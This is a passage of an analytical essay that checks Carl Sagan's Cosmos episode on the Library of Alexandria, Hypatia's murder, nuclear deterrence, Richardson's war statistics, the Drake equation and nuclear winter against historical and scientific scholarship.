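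These three people write for a living, and their comments came more than thirty years after the broadcast. They may well be fonder of books than most viewers were. Dreier and Mandelo agree that Sagan was right about what would come after the library. He told viewers that computers and satellites were making direct communication possible among billions of people, a change perhaps as important as the invention of writing. That was a good forecast for 1980. He also imagined "a planetary consciousness" linking all the brains on Earth, but nothing like that has happened.

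### The story Sagan told about Alexandria

Knowledge stored in libraries can be lost when a library is destroyed. At the end of the series, Sagan used the Library of Alexandria as an example of a loss that nuclear war would repeat on a larger scale. The Ptolemies, the Greek kings who ruled Egypt after Alexander the Great, founded the Library in the third century BC and paid scholars to work in it. Sagan asked why the science these scholars began did not lead directly to the modern world.

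In episode 13, *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), Sagan said he could not give "a simple answer". But he said there was no record of any scholar at the Library seriously challenging the political, economic or religious assumptions of the time: "The permanence of the stars was questioned. The justice of slavery was not." He added that nobody explained the discoveries to the people of the city, who gained little from them, so when a mob came to burn the Library down, nobody stopped it.

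Sagan ended with Hypatia, a mathematician, astronomer and philosopher whom he called the last scientist to work at the Library. In 415, followers of Cyril, the bishop of Alexandria, dragged her from her chariot and killed her. Sagan said the last remains of the Library were destroyed within a year, and he compared the loss to a civilization performing radical brain surgery on itself.

Sagan makes factual claims about what was lost and when, and he also claims that science fell because it lacked public support. That explanation could be true even if he had some of the facts wrong, but only if the fall he describes happened.

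### What was in the Library, and when it was lost

Sagan thought the Library probably held half a million scrolls. Ancient and later writers give figures from 40,000 to 700,000. The historian Roger Bagnall argued in *Alexandria: Library of Dreams* (2002) that the large figures are not credible. Scholars know the names of about 625 Greek authors who had lived by the end of the third century BC. At a generous 50 rolls each, they would have filled about 31,000. Copies, unknown authors and works in other languages would add to that, but it is hard to see how they could raise the total to half a million.

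If a roll held about 10,000 words, or 50,000 letters, half a million rolls would fill about 25,000 of Sagan's 500-page volumes. Bagnall's 31,000 rolls would fill about 1,600, not much more than the 1,000 volumes of the gene library.

There are at least five candidates for the Library's end:

- In 145 BC Ptolemy VIII drove many scholars out of the city. A surviving list of the librarians has an officer of the guard in the post soon afterwards.
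- In 48 BC Julius Caesar, under siege in Alexandria, set fire to ships in the harbour. Plutarch wrote that the fire destroyed the Library. Cassius Dio mentioned only storehouses of grain and books.
- In about 272 the emperor Aurelian's war to recover Egypt wrecked the palace quarter, where the Library had stood.
- In 391 or 392 a Christian crowd and Roman soldiers demolished the Serapeum, a temple that had housed a second, smaller collection.
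- In the 640s Arab forces took the city. The tale that they burned the books to heat the baths first appears more than five hundred years later, and most historians reject it.

None of these dates is 415 or 416. No ancient writer reports the destruction of any library in the year after Hypatia's death, or connects her with the Library at all. The destruction of the Serapeum most resembles the mob attack Sagan describes, and he may have had it in mind, since the book calls the temple's cellar the most that survives of the Library. But the surviving early accounts of the temple's destruction do not mention books, not even the one by Eunapius, a pagan who detested the people responsible. The historian Ammianus Marcellinus, writing at about that time, referred to the temple's libraries in the past tense. The best evidence that books were lost there is a remark by the Christian writer Orosius,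 a generation later, that he had seen empty bookcases in temples that "our own men" had plundered, though he did not say which temples.

Bagnall attributes the library's loss to decay, which is a more convincing explanation than a fire. Papyrus rots in a damp coastal city like Alexandria, so the library had to keep replacing its rolls. Once rulers stopped paying for replacements, the collection would have disappeared without anyone attacking it.

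Sagan noted that only seven of Sophocles' 123 plays survive, and compared this to having *Coriolanus* without *Hamlet*. A fire at the Library could not have caused this loss, because other places also had copies. The seven survived because teachers and scribes elsewhere kept copying them, and the others disappeared when people stopped copying them.

### Why a mob killed Hypatia

Sagan was right about Hypatia's murder itself. The main account is by Socrates of Constantinople, a Christian historian who wrote about 25 years later and condemned the killing. He says the killers used *ostraka*, a word that can mean shells but may here mean broken tiles.

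Sagan gave two motives for Hypatia's murder: her friendship with the Roman governor, and her standing as a symbol of learning, which the early Church largely identified with paganism. Historians put nearly all the emphasis on the first. Cyril, the city's bishop, and Orestes, the governor, were fighting for control of the city. Monks who supported Cyril had attacked Orestes in the street, and one hit him on the head with a stone. Hypatia had influence with Orestes, and people spread a rumour that she was keeping him from making peace with Cyril. Maria Dzielska, in *Hypatia of Alexandria* (1995), and Edward Watts, in *Hypatia* (2017), treat the killing as part of this struggle. Orestes was a Christian, as were several of Hypatia's students, including Synesius, who became a bishop and wrote her admiring letters.

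Some evidence supports the second motive. John of Nikiu, an Egyptian bishop writing in the seventh century, approved of Hypatia's murder and accused her of being devoted to magic and astrolabes (instruments for measuring the positions of stars). His account shows that some Christians came to see her astronomy as sorcery, but it is weak evidence of what the crowd thought in 415.

Sagan's birth date for Hypatia, 370, may also be wrong. Dzielska argued for about 355, which would make her around sixty when she died. Her name was not forgotten, since Socrates Scholasticus, Synesius and others wrote about her.

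Her death did not end science in Alexandria either. In the sixth century John Philoponus, who taught there, rejected Aristotle's claim that heavy objects fall in proportion to their weight, and pointed out that anyone could disprove it by dropping two objects of different weights. Archaeologists have excavated about twenty lecture halls in the city that were in use long after 415. Scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad copied, translated and corrected Greek science for much of the "thousand years of darkness" that Sagan said followed in the West.

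### Did science fall because the public had no part in it?

Sagan's causal claim rests mostly on an absence of evidence. He said there was no record of the Library's scholars challenging slavery, but also that nearly everything they wrote is lost. In *The Dragons of Eden* he had warned that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The episode mentions a partial exception, the Library's director Eratosthenes, who criticised Aristotle for dividing humanity into Greeks and barbarians, but Sagan dismissed this as a casual protest. He was probably right that most of these scholars accepted slavery, as most people in the ancient world did. But the fullest surviving attack on slave-owning from antiquity is a sermon by a Christian bishop, Gregory of Nyssa, from Hypatia's lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with a story of enlightened science against a backward Church.

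Sagan had a better case on technology. Heron of Alexandria designed temple doors that opened when a priest lit the altar fire, and a steam-driven ball that did no useful work. But Alexandrians also invented the force pump, which Romans used to fight fires. In a footnote in the book, Sagan makes an exception for Archimedes' water screw, which Egyptian farmers were still using in 1980.

Hypatia is a poor example of learning kept from the public. The philosopher Damascius, writing about a century after her death, said that she put on a philosopher's cloak, walked through the middle of the city and explained Plato and Aristotle to anyone who wanted to listen. Her subject there was philosophy, not astronomy, and Damascius may have embellished. But if he is roughly right, she did much of what Sagan wished the scholars had done. It didn't protect her, and her influence was part of what made her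 a target.

Some of the strongest complaints about Sagan's version now come from atheists such as Tim O'Neill, who runs the website History for Atheists. He blames *Cosmos* for much of the popular belief that Christians burned the Library and ended ancient science. In Sagan's defence, his version had circulated since the eighteenth century, and Dzielska's book appeared fifteen years after the series and Bagnall's article more than twenty. But the silence of the ancient writers was already known in 1980, and Sagan gave viewers no hint that historians disagreed about when or how the Library was lost.

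A smaller lesson still holds. Sagan had already written in chapter 11 that the health of a civilization can be tested by "how well we support our libraries". The Library of Alexandria depended on a few kings, and it faded when their successors lost interest. A public that valued it might have kept it going, but nobody can know, because no ancient city ever tried this.

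## Nuclear war and the odds that a civilization survives

Sagan thought nuclear war would repeat the loss of the Library of Alexandria everywhere at once. He argued that the weapons are powerful enough to end civilization, that deterrence can't prevent their use forever, that the record of past wars points to catastrophe, and that we may have heard nothing from other civilizations because they have already destroyed themselves. The war statistics, the passage on feigned madness and most of the medical detail appear only in the book, while the dream of a dead Earth appears only in the television series.

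The episode begins with two encounters between peoples. In 1786 the French explorer Lapérouse traded peacefully with the Tlingit of Alaska, and in 1521 Cortés destroyed the Aztec civilization. In chapter 12 of the book, Sagan uses these stories to guess how aliens might treat us. In the television version of *Cosmos*, he uses them as examples of people choosing life or death, and says everyone now faces that choice.

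### What the arsenals could do

Sagan compared the arsenals with the "blockbuster" bombs of the Second World War, which he said held twenty tons of TNT. He put the total dropped on cities in that war at two megatons (two million tons), equal to a hundred thousand blockbusters. The total is reasonable, since the Western Allies dropped about 3.4 million tons of bombs, many of them on railways, oil plants and troops. But his figure for the blockbuster is too high. The standard one weighed about two tons, and the heaviest bomb of the war about ten.

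By 1980 a single thermonuclear bomb could release two megatons. Sagan called this "one bomb with the destructive force of the Second World War", but the comparison holds only for energy, not destruction. A large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened, so the area its blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its yield. By that rule, one two-megaton bomb flattens about a forty-sixth of the area that 100,000 separate twenty-ton bombs would, though fire and fallout make up some of the difference.

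Sagan's figures for the arsenals agree with one another. He put them at "far more than 10,000 megatons", aimed at over 15,000 targets, and said a full exchange would equal a million Hiroshima bombs. At 13 kilotons per bomb, that is 13,000 megatons. At a rate of one Second World War per second, the arsenals would last an hour and 48 minutes, which is rather short for the "lazy afternoon" he described.

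In the book, Sagan multiplied a million Hiroshimas by 100,000 deaths each and got 100 billion deaths, about 22 times the world's population at the time. He knew this was impossible. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article for the newspaper magazine *Parade*, he wrote that "you cannot find anything like a million Hiroshimas to obliterate." He concluded that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could require. That is a good argument for cutting the arsenals, but it doesn't show that using them would end civilization.

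Sagan's argument depended on the after-effects of nuclear war. *Cosmos* describes the 1954 American test at Bikini, whose fifteen-megaton explosion was larger than planned and dropped radioactive ash on an atoll 150 kilometres away. The islanders received a little less than half the dose that kills an average person. Two-thirds of the children and a third of the adults later developed thyroid abnormalities, stunted growth or malignant tumours. Sagan wrote that a full nuclear war would also burn nitrogen in the upper air, producing oxides that destroy ozone, and that the extra ultraviolet light would damage crops and kill microorganisms. Dust would cool the Earth "a little". Radiation would weaken people's resistance to plague, and would kill birds more readily than the insects they eat.

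Sagan admitted that nobody knew how far this damage would go. The immediate toll was easier to estimate. In 1979, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large Soviet attack could kill up to about 160 million Americans. So in 1980 Sagan had strong evidence that a full war would wreck the countries that fought it, but the idea that it would kill everyone on Earth was only a plausible worry.

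### Why Sagan distrusted deterrence

Under the balance of terror, each side tells the other which acts would bring nuclear war. Sagan pointed out that these limits change, so each side must be sure that the other understands the new ones. Each side also tests how much the other will tolerate, and his examples included the Cuban missile crisis, bomber flights over the Arctic and the war in Afghanistan. The balance therefore depends on nobody making a serious mistake and, in Sagan's words, "on the reptilian passions not being seriously aroused".

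Evidence of mistakes was accumulating as Sagan wrote. In November 1979 a training tape loaded into an American warning computer showed a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false alarms. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Sagan was less careful about accidents, writing that there had been "perhaps no more than one or two accidental nuclear explosions", when none is known. In several accidents the conventional explosives in a bomb went off and scattered plutonium. He also called nuclear weapons almost "a home handicraft industry", although only governments have built them.

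Sagan's argument about passions does not depend on the triune brain model, which is anatomically wrong, because frightened or angry leaders could start a war whatever part of the brain is responsible. But the argument fits awkwardly with his parenthetical remark that ordinary wars require a great many people to become enraged together, while a very small number can start a nuclear one. Those few could be calm but misinformed. Machines produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and officers prevented a response by checking them against other sensors.

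Sagan's best point about deterrence is only in the book. He quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that a bluff the enemy believes is more useful than a serious threat the enemy takes for a bluff. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would save nobody, so it is hard to believe a sensible person who threatens to do it. A leader can make the threat more credible by seeming a little irrational. Sagan objected that you have to be very good at the pretence, and "after a while, you get used to it."

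President Nixon had tried a similar pretense in October 1969, when he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping Moscow would think him reckless enough to escalate over Vietnam. As far as anyone knows, Nixon never confused pretending to be reckless with being reckless, and Sagan gave no example of a leader who had. The pretense is still dangerous, because an enemy who believes it has a reason to prepare to strike first.

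### Richardson's curve

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson thought people could study wars as they study weather, by collecting records and looking for regularities. He gathered data on hundreds of wars between 1820 and 1945. He gave each a magnitude, M, the power to which ten must be raised to give the number of people killed, so a war of M = 3 kills a thousand people and one of M = 6 kills a million. The Second World War, with about 50 million dead, has M = 7.7. Richardson found that the more people a war kills, the longer the average wait for another of its size.

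Sagan extended this curve to the point where a war would kill everyone. In 1980 that meant 4.5 billion people, or M = 9.7. With population growth included, the curve reaches the world's population around the thirtieth century. But he argued that nuclear weapons had pushed the top of the curve down by "an unknown amount", and he shaded a region of the graph in which the wait for such a war would be only "another few decades".

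The thousand-year figure comes from data, although a war that killed everyone in 1980 would have been 90 times as deadly as the worst war on record. The figure of a few decades comes from Sagan's judgment about modern weapons, as he more or less said when he called the shifted curve "merely another way of saying what we have known for decades".

He did propose comparing wars before and after 1945 in more detail as a test. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has since done this. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset found Richardson's main claims largely correct. The sizes of wars follow a power law, and new wars begin at random, with the same chance each year. Clauset's 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states implies that wars ten times as deadly are about a third as frequent. It also gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths,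 with a plausible range of under 400 years to more than 11,000. The absence of very large wars since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from luck.

These results show neither the downward shift that Sagan feared nor an upward one. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied a longer record, 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and also saw no trend in the number of large wars during the last five hundred. They found that the very largest wars account for so many of the deaths that an average of past wars is a poor guide to how many people the next could kill, which supports Sagan's unease but not his date.

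The bigger difficulty is that a nuclear war might not grow as other wars do. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset and colleagues list the three ways a war can become large: it can start large, last a long time, or intensify. The length of past wars has little to do with how many people they killed, so intensification matters a great deal. A full nuclear exchange could reach its greatest intensity within hours, which no war in Richardson's data did.

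### The silence of the sky

Astronomers had heard nothing from other civilizations, and Sagan wondered whether societies like ours always destroy themselves. His reasoning comes from chapter 12, where he uses the Drake equation to estimate N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy able to use radio astronomy. Frank Drake of Cornell devised the equation, which starts with the number of stars and multiplies it by a series of factors.

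| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the galaxy | 4 × 10¹¹ | 400 billion stars |
| Fraction with planets | 1/3 | 130 billion systems |
| Suitable planets per system | 2 | 300 billion planets |
| Fraction on which life begins | 1/3 | 100 billion |
| Fraction of those that produce a technical civilization | 1/100 | 1 billion |

The last factor is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has such a civilization. Ours had used radio astronomy for a few decades of Earth's several billion years, less than one part in 10⁸. If others destroy themselves that quickly, N is about ten. If 1 percent of them survive, Sagan wrote, the factor is about 1/100 and N is about ten million.

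The second calculation works only if the survivors last about as long as their planets. If they last ten million years each, on planets that exist for ten billion, the factor is 1/100,000 and N is 10,000.

In *Cosmos with Cosmos Episode 12* (2014), Dreier judged both of Sagan's totals probably wrong but thought the equation useful for setting boundaries. Astronomers now know that nearly all stars have planets, so Sagan's estimate of one-third was too low. Dreier also notes the Rare Earth hypothesis, which would lower the totals because it holds that microbes may be fairly common while complex life is extremely rare. Nobody has measured how often life or intelligence arises. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced single guesses for each factor with the range of values that scientists consider possible. They found a substantial chance that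 we are alone in the galaxy, even without assuming that civilizations destroy themselves.

Sagan offered other explanations for the silence: we may be the first civilization, some unknown obstacle may prevent travel between the stars, or visitors may be watching us secretly. He preferred to think that nobody has had time to find us. He and William Newman calculated that a slowly growing civilization that set out a million years ago from 200 light-years away would be reaching us only about now, because it would have some 200,000 other stars to explore on the way. Astronomers had also completed only about 0.1 percent of the search he thought necessary. By his account, then, the silence was very weak evidence of self-destruction. A message would be more informative, since it would prove that some civilization had survived.

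### The dream and its odds

In the televised dream, Sagan approaches a planet whose lights go out. He looks it up in a galactic encyclopedia, which gives it a less than 1 percent chance of surviving a century. On the way home he hears Earth's broadcasts stop after a full nuclear exchange. The encyclopedia's entry for humanity gives the same odds. Sagan says, "We accepted the products of science. We rejected its methods."

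If the risk is constant, a 1 percent chance of surviving a century means a risk of about 4.5 percent a year (0.955^100 ≈ 0.01). The average wait for disaster would be about 22 years, close to the shaded region of Sagan's graph. The book's main text gives no figure for the chance of surviving a century, but a mock encyclopedia entry for humanity among its illustrations is usually quoted as giving 40 percent.

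| Basis for the odds | Survival per century | Risk per year | Chance of getting from 1980 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televised dream | 1% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Richardson's curve shifted to a 30-year wait | 4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Encyclopedia entry in the book | 40% | 0.9% | 66% |
| Richardson's curve with a 1,000-year wait | 90% | 0.1% | 96% |

Sagan presented the figure in the dream as fiction and did not derive it from anything, but viewers could easily have taken it for an astronomer's estimate.

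### What Sagan proposed

Sagan asked every nation to consider "a fundamental restructuring of economic, political, social, and religious institutions", but he did not say what the new institutions should look like. The first steps he proposed were more practical. Citizens would learn about war and then educate their governments, and governments would pay for research into its causes. The United States was spending $153 billion a year on defence, 8,500 times the $18 million it spent on its arms control agency.

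Sagan cited recent reforms as evidence that societies can change. Legal slavery had almost disappeared in two centuries, women were gaining political and economic power, and public revulsion had helped to stop some wars of aggression. These examples counter the claim that human nature rules out large reforms. They are weaker evidence that disarmament is possible, because a country could free its slaves without knowing whether its rivals had done the same, while two nuclear powers each need to know that the other is really giving up its weapons.

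In *Cosmos*, Sagan also reported that the neuropsychologist James Prescott had found, in an analysis of 400 preindustrial societies, that societies which cuddle their infants and tolerate sex before marriage are almost never violent. But Prescott's key result came from 49 societies, one of which didn't fit the pattern. Those 49 aren't separate tests, because neighbouring societies copy one another. Peaceful conditions might also make parents more affectionate, rather than the reverse. Sagan called for more work on the idea, and wrote that meanwhile everyone could contribute by "hugging our infants tenderly".

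### The response to the nuclear message

Reviewers in 1980 and 1981 mostly wrote about subjects other than nuclear war. The priest who reviewed *Cosmos* in *America* disputed Sagan's views on God, and *Reason*'s reviewer wrote before the last episode had aired.

The main exception was the evangelical theologian Pinnock, who in *Christianity Today* called Sagan politically naive for suggesting "that we all disarm, with the West leading the way". Pinnock wrote that this would result in rule by the Soviet Union, which was scientific and secular but also despotic. Sagan did not propose in the episode or in chapter 13 that the West should disarm first. But he said so little about how disarmament would work that a worried reader could assume he meant this, and Pinnock was right that it matters who disarms first.

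Defenders of deterrence had a stronger case than Pinnock's. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), though he was not answering Sagan. Waltz argued that leaders in 1914 could imagine a short, easy victory, but no leader can imagine one against an enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Because this is obvious, deterrence can work even when leaders are unwise. The weapons physicist Cohen instead attacked the premise about destruction. In *Irresponsible Warnings*, a reply to the writer Jonathan Schell, he denied that the arsenals were a serious threat to life on Earth.

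Sagan had anticipated the argument that decades of peace show nuclear war to be unlikely. He wrote in the book that because full-scale nuclear war had never happened, people somehow concluded that it never would, "but we can experience it only once." He was right to the extent that thirty-five years without a nuclear war can't prove that the yearly risk is low. If such a war killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe that the prediction of continued peace had failed.

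The reply also weakens Sagan's case, since he had no data on nuclear wars either. A full exchange would probably leave some survivors, as he expected in the book, and they would know it had happened, so the absence of one since 1980 is some evidence about the risk. If the risk were as high as in the dream, the world would have had about one chance in eight of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, so the peace is evidence against odds that bad. It is much weaker evidence about whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.9 percent a year.

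### Nuclear winter and the Cosmos Update

Sagan kept campaigning against nuclear war. In November 1981 he spoke at a Cornell teach-in, which MPR broadcast in June 1982 as *Preventing Nuclear War*. Weinstein's *Blinded by the Apocalypse* describes Sagan's two arrests at protests against nuclear testing in Nevada. Some evangelicals warmed to him. In 1986 *Christianity Today*'s *One Cheer for Carl Sagan* sympathised with his plea to act "for the species and the planet", and reported another Christian's view that believers need not fear nuclear destruction because the Bible predicts a different ending.

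By then Sagan had a much stronger reason to think that a nuclear war would affect everyone. In December 1983 he and four colleagues published calculations in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would change the climate. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the ground below darkens and cools. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures far from the coasts fell well below freezing for months. The book had mentioned only dust and slight cooling. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983), Sagan accepted that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others.

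Critics thought Sagan had not met them. According to *Smithsonian Magazine*, these critics included scientists as well as conservatives who supported nuclear weapons. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a more realistic climate model in 1986 and found a milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke didn't rise high enough, and he later admitted the mistake.

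The Cosmos Update to episode 13 dates from the end of the Cold War, when Turner Home Entertainment was cutting the series to make room for advertisements, according to *Star Stuff*. In it, Sagan welcomed the fall of walls between enemies and the first real cuts in nuclear arms, and said "perhaps we have, after all, decided to choose life." He added that about 50,000 weapons remained and a tiny fraction of them could cause a nuclear winter.

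The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 13,890 in early 2019, according to *A Conversation with Carl Sagan, Part III* (2020). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, about 9,600 of them in military stockpiles. The total has fallen since 2019 because the United States and Russia have dismantled retired warheads, while China is adding new ones. But the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

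Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, mainly over how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The US National Academies found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the harvest in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). If the smoke does rise high enough, the effect on food is severe. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State estimated in 2025 that world maize production would fall by 7 percent after a regional war and by 80 percent after a global one. Including ultraviolet damage from a depleted ozone layer, a danger Sagan had described in *Cosmos*, raised their worst case to 87 percent.
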